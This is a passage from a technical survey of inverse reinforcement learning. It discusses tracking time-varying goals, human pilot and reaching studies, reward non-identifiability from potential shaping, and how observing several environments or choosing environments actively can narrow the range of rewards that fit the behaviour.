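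Purging discards old data all at once. *Nonuniqueness and Convergence to Equivalent Solutions in Observer-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar, 2022) uses two history stacks, so that the learner can compute from one while filling the other. The new stack replaces the old one when its equations are well enough conditioned and enough time has passed. The paper uses purging to remove poor early estimates of the system's state, and its proof assumes that the expert's gain never changes. Purging could also remove data from an old goal, but only if the person keeps moving enough to fill the new stack. Without purging, the learner replaces an observation only if doing so improves the conditioning, so the most informative observations from the old goal, such as a large correction at the start of a flight, are replaced last.

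With change detection, the learner keeps all its data until it has evidence of a change, then discards the data and starts again. It is hard to decide how much evidence to require. Suppose the learner averages the pilot's gain over four seconds at a time and declares a change whenever the average falls below 2.5. With the same noise as before, a pilot whose gain is still 3 will set off a false alarm about once every three minutes. With 16-second averages, false alarms come about once every six days of flying, but a real change takes roughly four times as long to detect.

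A change of goal can leave no trace in behaviour. While the drone sits on the mark, for example, the best control is zero whether the pilot's gain is 3 or 2. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) describes similar cases for changes in a system's dynamics, where the system behaves exactly as before until someone intervenes. In reinforcement learning, the agent can look for changes itself. *DARLING* (2026) makes the agent probe its environment at regular intervals and restarts the learning when it detects a change. In IRL the person is the one acting, so the learner can't probe without interfering.

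### Weights that change with time

The learner can instead treat the cost weights as functions of time. This adds unknowns, and if the weights could change freely from moment to moment, some cost would explain almost any record, so the method has to limit how they change. Cao, Luo and Quan (2024), in *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Time-Varying Cost Weights*, use a neural network that updates as data arrive, propose a condition under which the solution is unique, and test the method in simulation. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the explanation with the fewest switches. For the drone pilot, this would be one switch, from 9 to 4. This approach suits abrupt changes better than gradual ones, since a pilot who slowly tires over an hour doesn't switch at any particular moment.

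Switching models work well when an agent moves between a few distinct goals. In a simulation from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025), a snake chased a reward on a 48-by-48 grid, and a new reward appeared at random whenever the snake caught the old one. The reward moved 48 times in 2,022 actions. Fitting each segment of the recording separately recovered the reward locations exactly, and the resulting policies matched 94% of the snake's actions.

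In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) trained a network to estimate how likely each of several intentions is at each step, given the observations so far. Their model predicted unseen behaviour better than rival methods in a simulated gridworld, for mice in a labyrinth and for robots handling objects. The network needs only past observations, so it could in principle run live, but they fitted it to recorded demonstrations.

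### A person who has arrived

A demonstrator who has settled at the goal supplies little new data, so a change of goal is especially hard to detect. With a gain of 3, a pilot whose drone starts one metre from the mark closes 95% of that distance in the first second, and after two seconds the drone is 2.5 millimetres away. If the pilot's gain then drops to 2, the control changes by only 2.5 millimetres per second, and ordinary measurement noise would hide the difference. The artificial data from the last section don't help, because the learner generates them from the controller it has already fitted, which reflects the old goal.

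Adding a known signal to the demonstrator's control, as in the earlier simulations, would let the learner detect the change, because it can subtract the signal to recover what the demonstrator did. Town and colleagues used a sum of 20 sine waves as the signal in their two-stack simulation.

This works for a computer program that always applies the same gain. With a human pilot, it means shaking the drone while the pilot is trying to hold it still. The pilot may fight the disturbance or give up on precision, and the learner then measures how the pilot copes with it. A weaker signal is less annoying but takes longer to reveal a change.

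People can also change faster than a practical window allows. *Continuous evaluation of cost-to-go for flexible reaching control and online decisions* cites experiments in which people adjusted their control mid-movement when the target changed. Even a correctly tracked gain doesn't show what has changed. The pilot's ratio falls from 9 to 4 if q drops to 4 because accuracy matters less, or if r rises to 2.25 because effort has become more unpleasant. A learner that fixes r at 1 will always attribute the change to q.

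### Evidence from pilots

In *Pilot Performance modeling via observer-based inverse reinforcement learning*, Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar (2023) want to build an assistant that recommends flight paths to suit each pilot's skill and preferences. They used a real four-rotor drone, but a computer program with a fixed linear controller flew it in place of a human pilot. In each of 13 flights lasting 200 seconds, the program flew the drone from a random starting point to a set position and held it there. The researchers added 75 sine waves to each of the program's four commands. Each wave was small, but their sum is typically about nine times as strong as a single wave.

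The learner recovered the program's gain almost exactly, but the cost it inferred was substantially different from the program's own and varied from flight to flight, depending on the learner's initial guess. If a learner starts again from a new guess, its cost estimate can change even though the pilot hasn't, so the gain is the safer quantity to monitor.

The estimation method was online, but the goal never changed and no human flew the drone. Town and colleagues say that experiments with human pilots are still needed, and that the added signal would need careful tuning to avoid becoming a nuisance.

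In *Human as an Actuator Dynamic Model Identification* (2026), a person used a joystick to fly a simulated drone to a marker in 15-second runs, three with the marker 10 metres away and three with it 20 metres away. A single model of the pilot reproduced the behaviour at both distances, which suggests that it captured something stable about the person. But the researchers fitted the model after the runs, when they already knew where the pilot was trying to go.

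### Evidence from reaching

The most detailed human evidence on changing weights comes from studies of a simple task, in which seated people reach for a vertical bar using only the shoulder and elbow. The studies use a version of maximum entropy IRL that needs few demonstrations, from *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025). The learner computes the best path under its current weights and compares it with the demonstration. It accepts a change in the weights only if the new path is closer to the demonstration in features or cost. The paper's own tests used a simulated point mass and a simulated robot arm, with constant weights, complete demonstrations and no human data.

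Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then applied the method to people. They divided each reach into equal time segments and gave each segment its own weights on seven features, including energy, joint speed and joint acceleration. For each of five starting postures, they fitted the weights to ten reaches by one person. They then tested the weights on ten more reaches by the same person and 20 by someone else. The errors below are averages in degrees of joint angle.

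| Segments | Weights per posture | Reaches used for fitting | New reaches, same person | Reaches by another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 42 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 56 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

Letting the weights vary reduced the error for the other person by about 30%. Using eight segments instead of six improved the predictions for the first person but made them slightly worse for the second, as one would expect if the extra weights were fitting the first person's habits. But with only one person in each role, the difference is too small to be sure of.

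Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues extended the work to 15 people in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using separate weights for every two recorded time steps. When they fitted these weights separately for each person and posture, the average error was 9.6 degrees, compared with 15.4 for fixed weights from an earlier study. They also fitted a single set of changing weights to everyone and report an error of 11.2 degrees, about 27% lower than with the fixed weights. But their results for the five postures average about 12.5 degrees, which is only about a fifth lower, and the 11.2 figure is identical to the one for a single posture in the person-by-person analysis. In three of the five postures, the shared weights predicted the shoulder angle no better than the fixed weights did, so the improvement in those postures came from the elbow.

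The earlier study also differed in its fitting method, so the comparison with it changes two things at once. The smaller study is better evidence that letting the weights change helps, since it used one method throughout. The larger study fitted its shared weights to reaches from all 15 people, so it doesn't show how well those weights would predict the reaches of someone new.

The two analyses of these recordings disagree about what people minimise. *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, the 2011 study that supplied the data, attributed 58% of a typical subject's cost to energy and 28% to joint acceleration. *An inverse optimization approach to understand human acquisition of kinematic coordination* gives that study's averages as 40% for energy and 35% for smooth joint movement. Mehrdad and colleagues find that joint acceleration dominates, especially at the start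 and end of a reach, and that energy matters little. They argue that the older weights predict the movements so badly that many other combinations would do equally well. The objection is reasonable, but their own shared weights still produce errors of about 12 degrees.

In both reaching studies, the researchers fitted the weights after the movements were over. Westermann, Lin and Kulić (2020), in *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives*, did the same for standing jumps to three distances, sliding a window along each recording. Weights that rise and fall in the same way on every reach describe the phases of a practised movement. These experiments did not test the different problem of following someone who changes their mind halfway.

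### Evidence from people who correct robots

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) treats a push on a robot arm as evidence of what the person wants, and the robot updates its objective while still moving. In user studies with a seven-jointed arm, people spent less time and effort on corrections than they did with a conventional controller that didn't learn from them. Pushing also avoids the excitation problem, because the person supplies informative motion when they want something to change.

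Pushes are imprecise, however. Someone who presses the arm down to keep a cup close to the table may also nudge it sideways. A robot that treats the whole push as deliberate will learn a preference the person doesn't have, and the person then has to undo it. The researchers therefore tried letting each correction change only one feature's weight. This worked better in simulations with noisy users, and participants in a user study preferred it, though a person who wants two things changed presumably has to push twice.

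In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) had the robot interpret a series of pushes together during the task. In remote and in-person experiments, people conveyed their objective better this way than when the robot treated each push separately or waited for the final path.

Both methods learn online, but the experiments tested whether people could correct a robot that had the wrong objective. They don't show how quickly the robot would follow someone whose objective changed. *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (2024) is closer to that problem. It models the person and the machine as two players controlling the same system, each with their own cost function, and adapts the machine's control to its estimate of the person's cost function. The evidence so far comes from simulations, and a study with human subjects is planned.

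### Goals that the researchers supplied

In the reaching studies, the researchers specified the person's goal by entering the position of the bar as a fixed constraint in the calculation. The learner inferred how the person weighted acceleration, energy and five other features, all chosen by the researchers. The joystick pilot likewise flew to a marker that the researchers had placed.

Such weights could help a robot predict an arm movement or hand over a cup more smoothly. They are not a good measure of a person's values, because they describe how someone moves and not why. If a participant gave up coffee, they might never reach for the cup again, but the weights on their joint acceleration would stay the same.

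## Which different rewards explain the same behaviour?

Watching a person for ever would not reveal a single reward, even if the person had one fixed goal and never made a mistake. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out, or at least narrow the candidates to a class of equivalent rewards. Which rewards count as equivalent depends on what the machine will use them for. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For a route planner, the fitting rewards need to agree only on the best route. If a road closes and the planner has to pick the second-best route, they have to agree on that too.

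### What a perfect demonstrator leaves open

A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, fits any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) call this case pathological in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward that gives one point for each action the learner saw the person take, and zero for any other action, also fits. Neither is useful for alignment, because a machine that maximises a constant has no reason to prefer one action to another, and the second reward only restates what the learner saw the person do.

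Adding the same number to a reward in every state is usually harmless. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.9, adding 1 raises the value of every policy by 10, so their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the machine is able to end the task. The mountain car in Ng and Russell's experiments loses a point for every step until it reaches the top. If someone adds 2 to its reward for each step, it gains a point per step and does best by never reaching the top. A learner watching the car could tell these two rewards apart, since they produce opposite behaviour. The danger arises when a learner infers a reward from a task that never ends and a machine then uses it in one that can end.

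Multiplying a reward by a positive number is also harmless, unless a machine has to weigh one person's reward against another's, as with the two people sharing a car.

A record of someone's behaviour contains little about the places they avoid. If a person never wades into the river beside the path, the learner can infer that wading isn't worth it, but the reward for it could be −1 or −1,000. Suppose a machine later considers a shortcut along the bank that saves 0.1 points but carries a 1% chance of slipping in. The expected loss from slipping is 0.01 under the first reward and 10 under the second, so the shortcut is worth taking only under the first. For states the person could not have reached, the record doesn't even put an upper limit on the reward.

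A demonstrator who always acts optimally also doesn't reveal how they rank the other options. Someone who always goes to the café might prefer the library to home or home to the library, and the learner will need to know which if the café closes. Skalse's doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), proves by counting that this ambiguity is unavoidable. With two states and two actions, there are at most nine patterns of optimal actions, because in each state the optimal choice is one action, the other, or either. But there are infinitely many ways to rank the possible policies, so some different rankings must produce the same pattern.

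### Potential shaping

The least obvious ambiguity comes from potential shaping. It starts from any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds its discounted change to the reward for each move from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole journey, the γΦ(s′) added at one step cancels the −Φ(s) at the next. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the person started. Every policy's value changes by that amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

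In the example with two places, home and the café, the person can choose either place next. The true reward is 0 for each step at home and 1 for each step at the café, and we add a potential of 5 at the café. Choosing the café from home now scores 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and choosing home scores 0. At the café, staying scores 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5 and leaving scores 1 − 5 = −4. For someone who starts at the café, the value of staying for ever falls from 10 to 5, and the value of going home for good falls from 1 to −4. Both fall by 5, so staying is still the better choice.

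Suppose the person makes these choices by pressing one of two buttons in a self-driving car, and a mechanic swaps the wires. The café button now leads home and the home button leads to the café. The learner plans again with the new wiring, but it has stored its scores by button. Pressing the café button at home still scores 4.5 and now keeps the car at home, so the learner can repeat it at every step for a total of 45. Going to the café first and then coming back would total only 36.9. The car therefore stays at home for ever, which has a true value of 0, when pressing the other button would have given 9.

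If the learner had stored its scores by destination, it would have planned correctly, because arriving at the café from home would still score 4.5, whichever button led there. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues that shaping of this kind preserves the best policies in every environment. But before the swap, pressing the café button and arriving at the café always happened together, so the learner could not tell from the record whether to attach the score to the button or the destination.

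Storing scores by destination doesn't help if the discount factor changes. With a potential of 20 at the café, staying there scores −1 per step and arriving from home scores 18. At γ = 0.9, going to the café and staying is worth 18 − 9 = 9. At γ = 0.99, the same plan is worth 18 − 99 = −81, so a machine using the higher discount factor would stay at home, although going to the café is better under the true reward at either discount factor.

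### What noisy choices reveal

People who sometimes take the worse option reveal more about their reward than people who always take the better one, provided their mistakes follow a known rule. Mistakes that follow no known rule add further ambiguity. An entropy-regularised demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping choices varied, and therefore follows the choice rule of maximum causal entropy IRL. If the reward were constant, this demonstrator would choose home and the café equally often, so a learner that sees the café chosen 90% of the time can rule out a constant reward. If the learner also knows how noisy the demonstrator's choices are, it can rule out a doubled reward, but it still can't distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping.

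The reason lies in the choice rule. With the weight on the entropy bonus set to 1, the logarithm of an action's probability is its long-run value minus the value of the state:

ln P(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

Rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = ln P(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

With enough data, the learner can estimate the choice probabilities and the transitions, but it never observes V. Cao and colleagues prove that the data place no restriction on V, because for any function v of the state, the formula gives exactly one reward that produces the observed behaviour and has v as its value function. Substituting this reward into the definition of long-run value confirms the result, since it gives Q(s, a) = ln P(a | s) + v(s). The value of the state is then ln Σ exp(Q), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one, and the choice rule returns the original probabilities.

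Any two rewards that fit the same behaviour therefore differ only by potential shaping, averaged over possible next states. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains why. Choice probabilities depend only on differences between the actions available in the same state, so a change that raises all their long-run values equally has no effect on behaviour. A task with n states and k actions has nk unknown rewards, but the record contains only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, so n numbers remain free. In the home-and-café example, there are four rewards, two probabilities and two free numbers.

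Suppose the person chooses the café 90% of the time from either place. These three rewards all predict exactly that:

| What the reward favours | At home, choose café | At home, choose home | At café, choose café | At café, choose home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the café, wherever the person is | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| Being at the café | −2.30 | −2.30 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Setting out for the café, but not being there | 8.89 | −2.30 | −1.11 | −12.30 |

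The first reward comes from setting v to zero everywhere, the second from setting it to 2.44 at the café and zero at home, and the third from setting it to −10 at the café and zero at home. The three rewards describe people with quite different motives, and watching this person in this environment for longer would not help the learner choose between them.

Cao and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a random task with ten states and five actions. They gave the learner the exact policy and transition probabilities, so it had no sampling error, and ran it from six random starting points. The learner reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not recover the true reward. When they also gave it the policy for the same reward under a second discount factor, it recovered the reward up to a constant.

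Economists had reached the same result earlier, which Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on dynamic discrete choice. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends it to continuous states and actions in tasks of fixed length. There, behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in situations that have no chance of occurring. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the paper also shows which combinations of weights the data cannot determine. Changing the weights in these directions does not change the learner's objective, so a designer can look for them before trusting the weights.

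### When the reward depends only on the state

Only the second reward in the table doesn't depend on the action. A learner that assumes the true reward has this form can discard the other two. It also recovers the size of the preference, which is the same gap of 2.44 as in the Boltzmann example. It can't determine a constant added to both places, but that is harmless here.

This works because, from either place, the person can stay or move to the other. Cao and colleagues give a general condition, which is simplest when each action has only one possible outcome. In that case, two states are linked if there is a state from which the person can reach either one in a single step. The data determine a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. The same condition applies when outcomes are uncertain, provided the available actions are varied enough.

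An ordinary routine can break the condition. Suppose a person chooses between the café and the gym each morning, and between home and the cinema each evening. The two steps always alternate, so the person never chooses between a morning place and an evening place. Adding 0.9 to the reward of every morning place and subtracting 1 from that of every evening place does not change the person's choices, because with γ = 0.9 the two cancel. The learner can find out whether the person prefers the café to the gym, but not whether they value their mornings more than their evenings. A machine that could lengthen one at the expense of the other would have no basis for choosing which to lengthen.

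The data can sometimes show that the state-only assumption is wrong. In the home-and-café example, a state-only reward implies that the person is as likely to choose the café from home as from the café. If they choose it 90% of the time from home and 60% of the time from the café, no state-only reward fits. But matching probabilities don't prove the assumption right, since the other two rewards in the table also predict them.

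Economists usually assume, as mentioned earlier, that the reward of one action in each state is known. Kang calls this action an anchor. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine. If choosing home is the anchor and scores zero, choosing the café scores 2.20 from either place. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, which is true for describing behaviour in one environment. But if the buttons in the car were swapped, the café button would still score 2.20 under this reward, and the car would again stay at home. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks one reward from the class by a least-squares criterion, which likewise makes the answer unique without adding evidence about the person.

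Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to learn the split between reward and potential. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's moves from the learner's, and builds the classifier's score from two parts, one meant to be the reward and the other the potential. Kang shows that even perfect training recovers only ln P(a | s), which the learner could have estimated by counting the expert's choices. The split is reliable only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are well enough connected and covered, and training reaches its exact optimum; otherwise, the shaping ambiguity returns.

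### Using the reward somewhere else

Potential shaping does not change how a reward ranks policies if the machine acts in the same environment as the person, with the same discount factor. Skalse proves that if the person follows either the Boltzmann or the maximum causal entropy rule, all rewards that fit the person's behaviour rank policies in the same order. If a perfect demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time, and the learner knows this, the fitting rewards have the same best policies but can rank the others differently. If the demonstrator may leave out some optimal actions, even the best policies can differ between fitting rewards, since a constant reward then fits too. All these results assume that the learner has the right model of how the person chooses.

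The guarantee disappears when the environment changes. Recall the walk to the office, where the café is open four mornings in five. Let the person's reward be x for finding the café open and y for finding it closed. Choices made before the person knows which it will be depend only on the average:

0.8x + 0.2y

The true values are x = 2 and y = 0, with an average of 1.6. But x = 1 and y = 4 have the same average, so a learner could conclude that the person would rather find the café closed. As long as the opening hours stay the same, this incorrect reward still gives good advice. If the café starts opening only one morning in ten, the true average falls to 0.2, and the person should go straight to the office. Under the learned reward, the average rises to 3.7. This makes the detour appear to be worth 11.4, against 9 for the direct route, so the machine sends the person to the café even though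 it is usually closed.

Skalse shows that wherever an action's outcome probabilities differ between the two environments, the rewards that fit the first can give that action any immediate reward in the second. In the example, the new average is 0.2 + 0.875y, and y can be any number as long as x compensates. This is a worst case. A sensible designer would tell the learner that a closed café is worth nothing, and the learner would then predict correctly, but it would be relying on the designer's knowledge of cafés. The theorem also assumes that rewards can depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, this kind of error cannot occur, although shaping still can.

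### Two motions and one pilot

Control engineers face the same ambiguities. For the one-dimensional drone, with ẋ = u and a cost of 9x² + u² per second, the pilot's best control is u = −3x. Adding a term 2cxu to the cost, for any number c, does not change the best control, because 2cxu is the rate at which cx² changes. Over any flight that starts at x₀ and ends at the mark, the term adds −cx₀² to the total cost, however the pilot gets there. This is potential shaping in continuous time. Engineers usually exclude it by assuming that the cost has no terms that multiply position by control. Cao and colleagues show, for a noisy version of the problem, that without this assumption two numbers stay free besides the constant, even if the reward must be quadratic.

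A different ambiguity appears when the drone can move in two directions. Let x₁ be its sideways distance from the mark and x₂ its height above or below it, each with its own control. The learner sees the pilot apply u₁ = −3x₁ and u₂ = −2x₂. Every cost of the following form explains this, for any positive r₁ and r₂:

r₁(9x₁² + u₁²) + r₂(4x₂² + u₂²)

The sideways gain of 3 determines the balance between accuracy and effort in that direction, and the gain of 2 does the same for height. Since neither motion affects the other, the pilot never has to give up accuracy in one direction to improve it in the other, so an observer cannot tell how much they care about one relative to the other. Setting r₁ = 1 by convention, as the earlier methods did, fixes the overall scale but still leaves r₂ free.

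Such systems are common. Town and colleagues point out that linear models of aircraft usually separate motion along the flight path from sideways motion. The separation can be hard to spot, since a change of coordinates can mix the two motions so that every variable seems to affect every other.

Two recent papers offer ways to test whether more than one objective explains the same behaviour. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) defines an index that, when positive, guarantees that the cost is unique up to scale. For the two-motion drone, the index would have to be zero. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) covers controllers that plan a few steps ahead, carry out the first and plan again. If only finitely many objectives fit, a computer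 can list them all to check whether there is more than one. Otherwise the fitting objectives form a continuum.

### An observer that accepts several answers

The history stack methods break down in these cases, because the inverse (ΣᵀΣ)⁻¹ in their least-squares formula doesn't exist if several sets of weights fit. Town and colleagues' regularised history stack observer avoids the inverse. It corrects the weights W continuously at the rate

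Ẇ = −KΣᵀ(ΣW + b)

As before, Σ and b come from the stored equations, so ΣW + b measures how far the current weights are from satisfying them. The matrix K sets the strength of the corrections. In their simulations, they used K = (ΣᵀΣ + εI)⁻¹, where the small number ε ensures that the inverse exists. The corrections stop at any weights that satisfy the equations.

Ridge regression, a standard remedy for equations with many solutions, adds a similar ε but also shrinks the weights towards zero, so its solution never satisfies the equations exactly. The observer does not shrink the weights, and without noise its error goes to zero for any ε.

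Satisfying the stored equations is not enough by itself, because the weights might fit those few moments and fail elsewhere. Town and colleagues call a cost equivalent if it satisfies the full optimality equation and its best controller has the same gains as the expert's. They prove that the observer approaches such a cost if the stored data meet three conditions:

- The stored states cover every direction in which the system can move, which fixes the gains.
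- The products of the state variables are varied enough for the optimality equation to hold everywhere. For the drone, observations with only a sideways error or only a height error would not suffice, because the learner also needs moments when both are off.
- At least one set of weights satisfies all the stored equations exactly. An optimal expert ensures this once the learner's estimates of the hidden states are accurate.

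The learner can check all three while it runs. The proof also requires that the expert's motion stay informative long enough for the learner to replace its early, inaccurate data several times, and that the estimated control weights remain usable.

Town and colleagues' main simulation had three states, three controls and 14 unknown parameters. They built it from separate motions and then mixed the coordinates. They added a signal made of 20 sine waves to the expert's controls so that there were more frequencies than unknowns. The observer's gains came close to the expert's, but it settled on a different cost. Ridge regression on all the recorded data failed to find an equivalent cost. The data conditions did not hold throughout the run, so they are sufficient but not necessary.

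They then changed one number in the dynamics model from −0.2 to 1, which removed the hidden separation. The same observer now recovered the true cost, so its earlier failure was due to the problem rather than the algorithm.

When several cost functions fit the behaviour, the learner's answer depends on its initial guess, as it did for Jabbari Asl and Uchibe's method. In the two-motion drone example, with r₁ fixed at 1 and the K from the simulations, a learner that starts with every other weight at 1 ends at r₂ = 1/3, while one that starts with them at 9 ends at r₂ = 3. Both sets of weights make the drone fly exactly as the pilot does.

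Suppose a fault then forces the drone to stay one metre off the mark, either sideways or in height. The penalty for a sideways error is 9 per second under both versions. The penalty for a height error is 1.33 per second under the first and 12 under the second, so the drone would be off in height under the first version and off to the side under the second. The pilot would also prefer one error to the other, but their flying didn't show which.

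## Can more environments or better tests remove the ambiguity?

A second environment can expose a false reward that fits the first one perfectly. When the mechanic swapped the two buttons in the self-driving car, the learner's shaped reward kept the car at home for ever. If the learner had also watched the person use the rewired car, it would have seen them press the other button to go to the café, which doesn't fit the shaped reward. Potential shaping is harmless in the original car because leaving the café subtracts the score earned for arriving. After the swap, pressing the original café button still earns that score, but the car never reaches the café and so never loses the score by leaving.

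Cao and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the reward up to a constant from behaviour in two environments. This works if two demonstrators, or one person observed twice, have the same reward and follow the entropy-regularised choice rule, and if their discount factors or transition probabilities differ in the right way.

### Solving for the missing values

The learner's problem in a single environment is that it never observes the value function v. A second environment gives another expression for the same reward, with its own unknown value function w, and the learner can set the two equal:

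ln P₁(a | s) + v(s) − γ₁E₁[v(s′)] = ln P₂(a | s) + w(s) − γ₂E₂[w(s′)]

With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations for 2n unknowns.

In the home-and-café example, the person chooses the café 90% of the time from either place, with γ = 0.9. Suppose that on some days each move carries a 50% chance that the outing ends. This halves the discount factor to 0.45, and on those days the person chooses the café only 75% of the time. Let g₁ be the café's value minus home's value on ordinary days, and g₂ the same gap on the shorter outings. Subtracting the equation for choosing home at home from the one for choosing home at the café gives

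g₁ = g₂

Subtracting it from the equation for choosing the café at home gives

ln 9 − 0.9g₁ = ln 3 − 0.45g₂

The gap is therefore ln 3 / 0.45, or 2.44, which matches someone who likes being at the café. Someone who chooses the café only out of habit would still have chosen it 90% of the time, and someone who likes setting out for it but not being there would have chosen it 99.9% of the time. All three behave identically on ordinary days.

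Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the requirement into a test that a computer can run. For each action, the test puts the matrices I − γ₁P_a and I − γ₂P′_a side by side, where P_a and P′_a are that action's transition matrices in the two environments, and then stacks the results for all actions. The learner can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the stack has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of its equations are independent and only the constant is left undetermined. In the example, three of the four equations are independent, as the test requires.

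Changing only the discount factor removes the ambiguity under the same condition that lets a learner identify a state-only reward from one demonstrator. It therefore doesn't help with the person who alternates between morning and evening places, whatever their discount factor.

### When the environments are too similar

The rank test assumes that the learner knows the choice probabilities exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that a learner with finite data can infer a badly wrong reward even when the test is passed. In the café version of the paper's example, a faulty car goes home 75% of the time, whichever button the person presses. A second car goes home 25% of the time, except that one button, pressed at home, makes staying there slightly more likely. This pair passes the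 rank test, but a learner could still conclude that the person hates the café when they love it. In a new environment where the buttons have a real effect, a machine with this reversed reward loses about 4.8 points, when each step at the café is worth 1.

If the special button changes the odds by one percentage point, someone who likes the café presses the button 49.8% of the time, and someone who dislikes the café just as much presses it 50.2% of the time. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take more than 100,000 presses.

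Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with principal angles. Each environment has a set of reward changes that don't affect behaviour, and the angle measures how much these sets differ between two environments. Ignoring constants added to the reward, which no environment reveals, swapping the car's buttons gives an angle of 84°, out of a maximum of 90°. If the second car keeps the original wiring but its café button leads home one time in a hundred, the angle is only 0.3°. In the worst case, an error in the estimated choices then produces an error about 400 times larger in the reward, compared with 1.5 times for the swapped buttons.

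A reward learned from two demonstrators in sufficiently different environments provably works under any transition probabilities, to within a chosen tolerance. A reward learned from only one demonstrator is guaranteed to work in environments close enough to the original. Both guarantees require every policy to visit every state with some minimum frequency, so they don't cover environments with states the demonstrator can avoid completely.

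### What no number of environments reveals

A learner cannot infer some preferences from behavior, no matter how many environments it observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any task with an exogenous variable, one that the person's actions don't affect, such as the weather or the stock market. Adding 5 points to the reward for every sunny day raises the value of every policy equally, because no policy brings more sunshine. Observing people in ten different climates would not reveal whether they like sunshine, unless the data included their choice of where to live.

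The gap does no harm if the machine can't change the weather either. More generally, a reward that fits two demonstrators still gives the best policy in a third environment if the changes to the reward that they leave open don't affect which behaviour is best there. Rolland and colleagues use this kind of condition to guarantee that a reward transfers to a new environment even when it isn't fully identified.

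A capable machine, however, may control things that people never could. Suppose it runs a city's power stations and can trade air quality against the price of electricity. Residents had no say over air quality, so their daily routines contain no evidence of how much they would pay to improve it.

### Letting the learner choose where to watch

Some environments are much more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two gridworlds with the same reward features but different layouts. A reward learned in the first gridworld works in both, but one learned only in the second can contain errors that appear when it is used in the first, even if feedback in the second was unlimited.

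In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner picks an environment from a fixed list in each round. The demonstrator performs the task there, and the learner updates its estimate of the reward, a weighted sum of known features. To compare environments, the learner calculates how strongly the demonstrator's choices in each would respond to small changes in the weights. At first its estimate is too poor for this calculation, so it works through the list in turn. It then picks the environment it expects to provide the most information about the combinations of weights it knows least about.

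After the warm-up, the bound on the largest loss in any listed environment is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. A longer list lengthens the warm-up but does not change this rate. In environments outside the list, parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals may cause additional loss, which more demonstrations in the listed environments can't reduce.

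Villin and colleagues tested this on random tasks with 20 states and five actions. The learner could choose from ten environments and saw 100 simulated demonstrations. The table gives the largest loss in 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. Environments in the "evenly varied" lists all differed from each other to a similar degree, while the "unevenly varied" lists contained some near-duplicates and some environments unlike the rest.

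| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

With the evenly varied list, almost all the improvement came from seeing several environments, and choosing among them added little. Choosing mattered when many environments on the list were redundant. The version without a warm-up did best, although the proof does not cover it.

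The last two rows are a problem for the usual argument for IRL, that rewards transfer better than policies. When the learner saw only one environment, copying the demonstrator's behaviour gave smaller losses than inferring a reward. This was a hard test for IRL because every state-action pair had its own unknown reward, but a learner that knows nothing about what people value would face the same difficulty.

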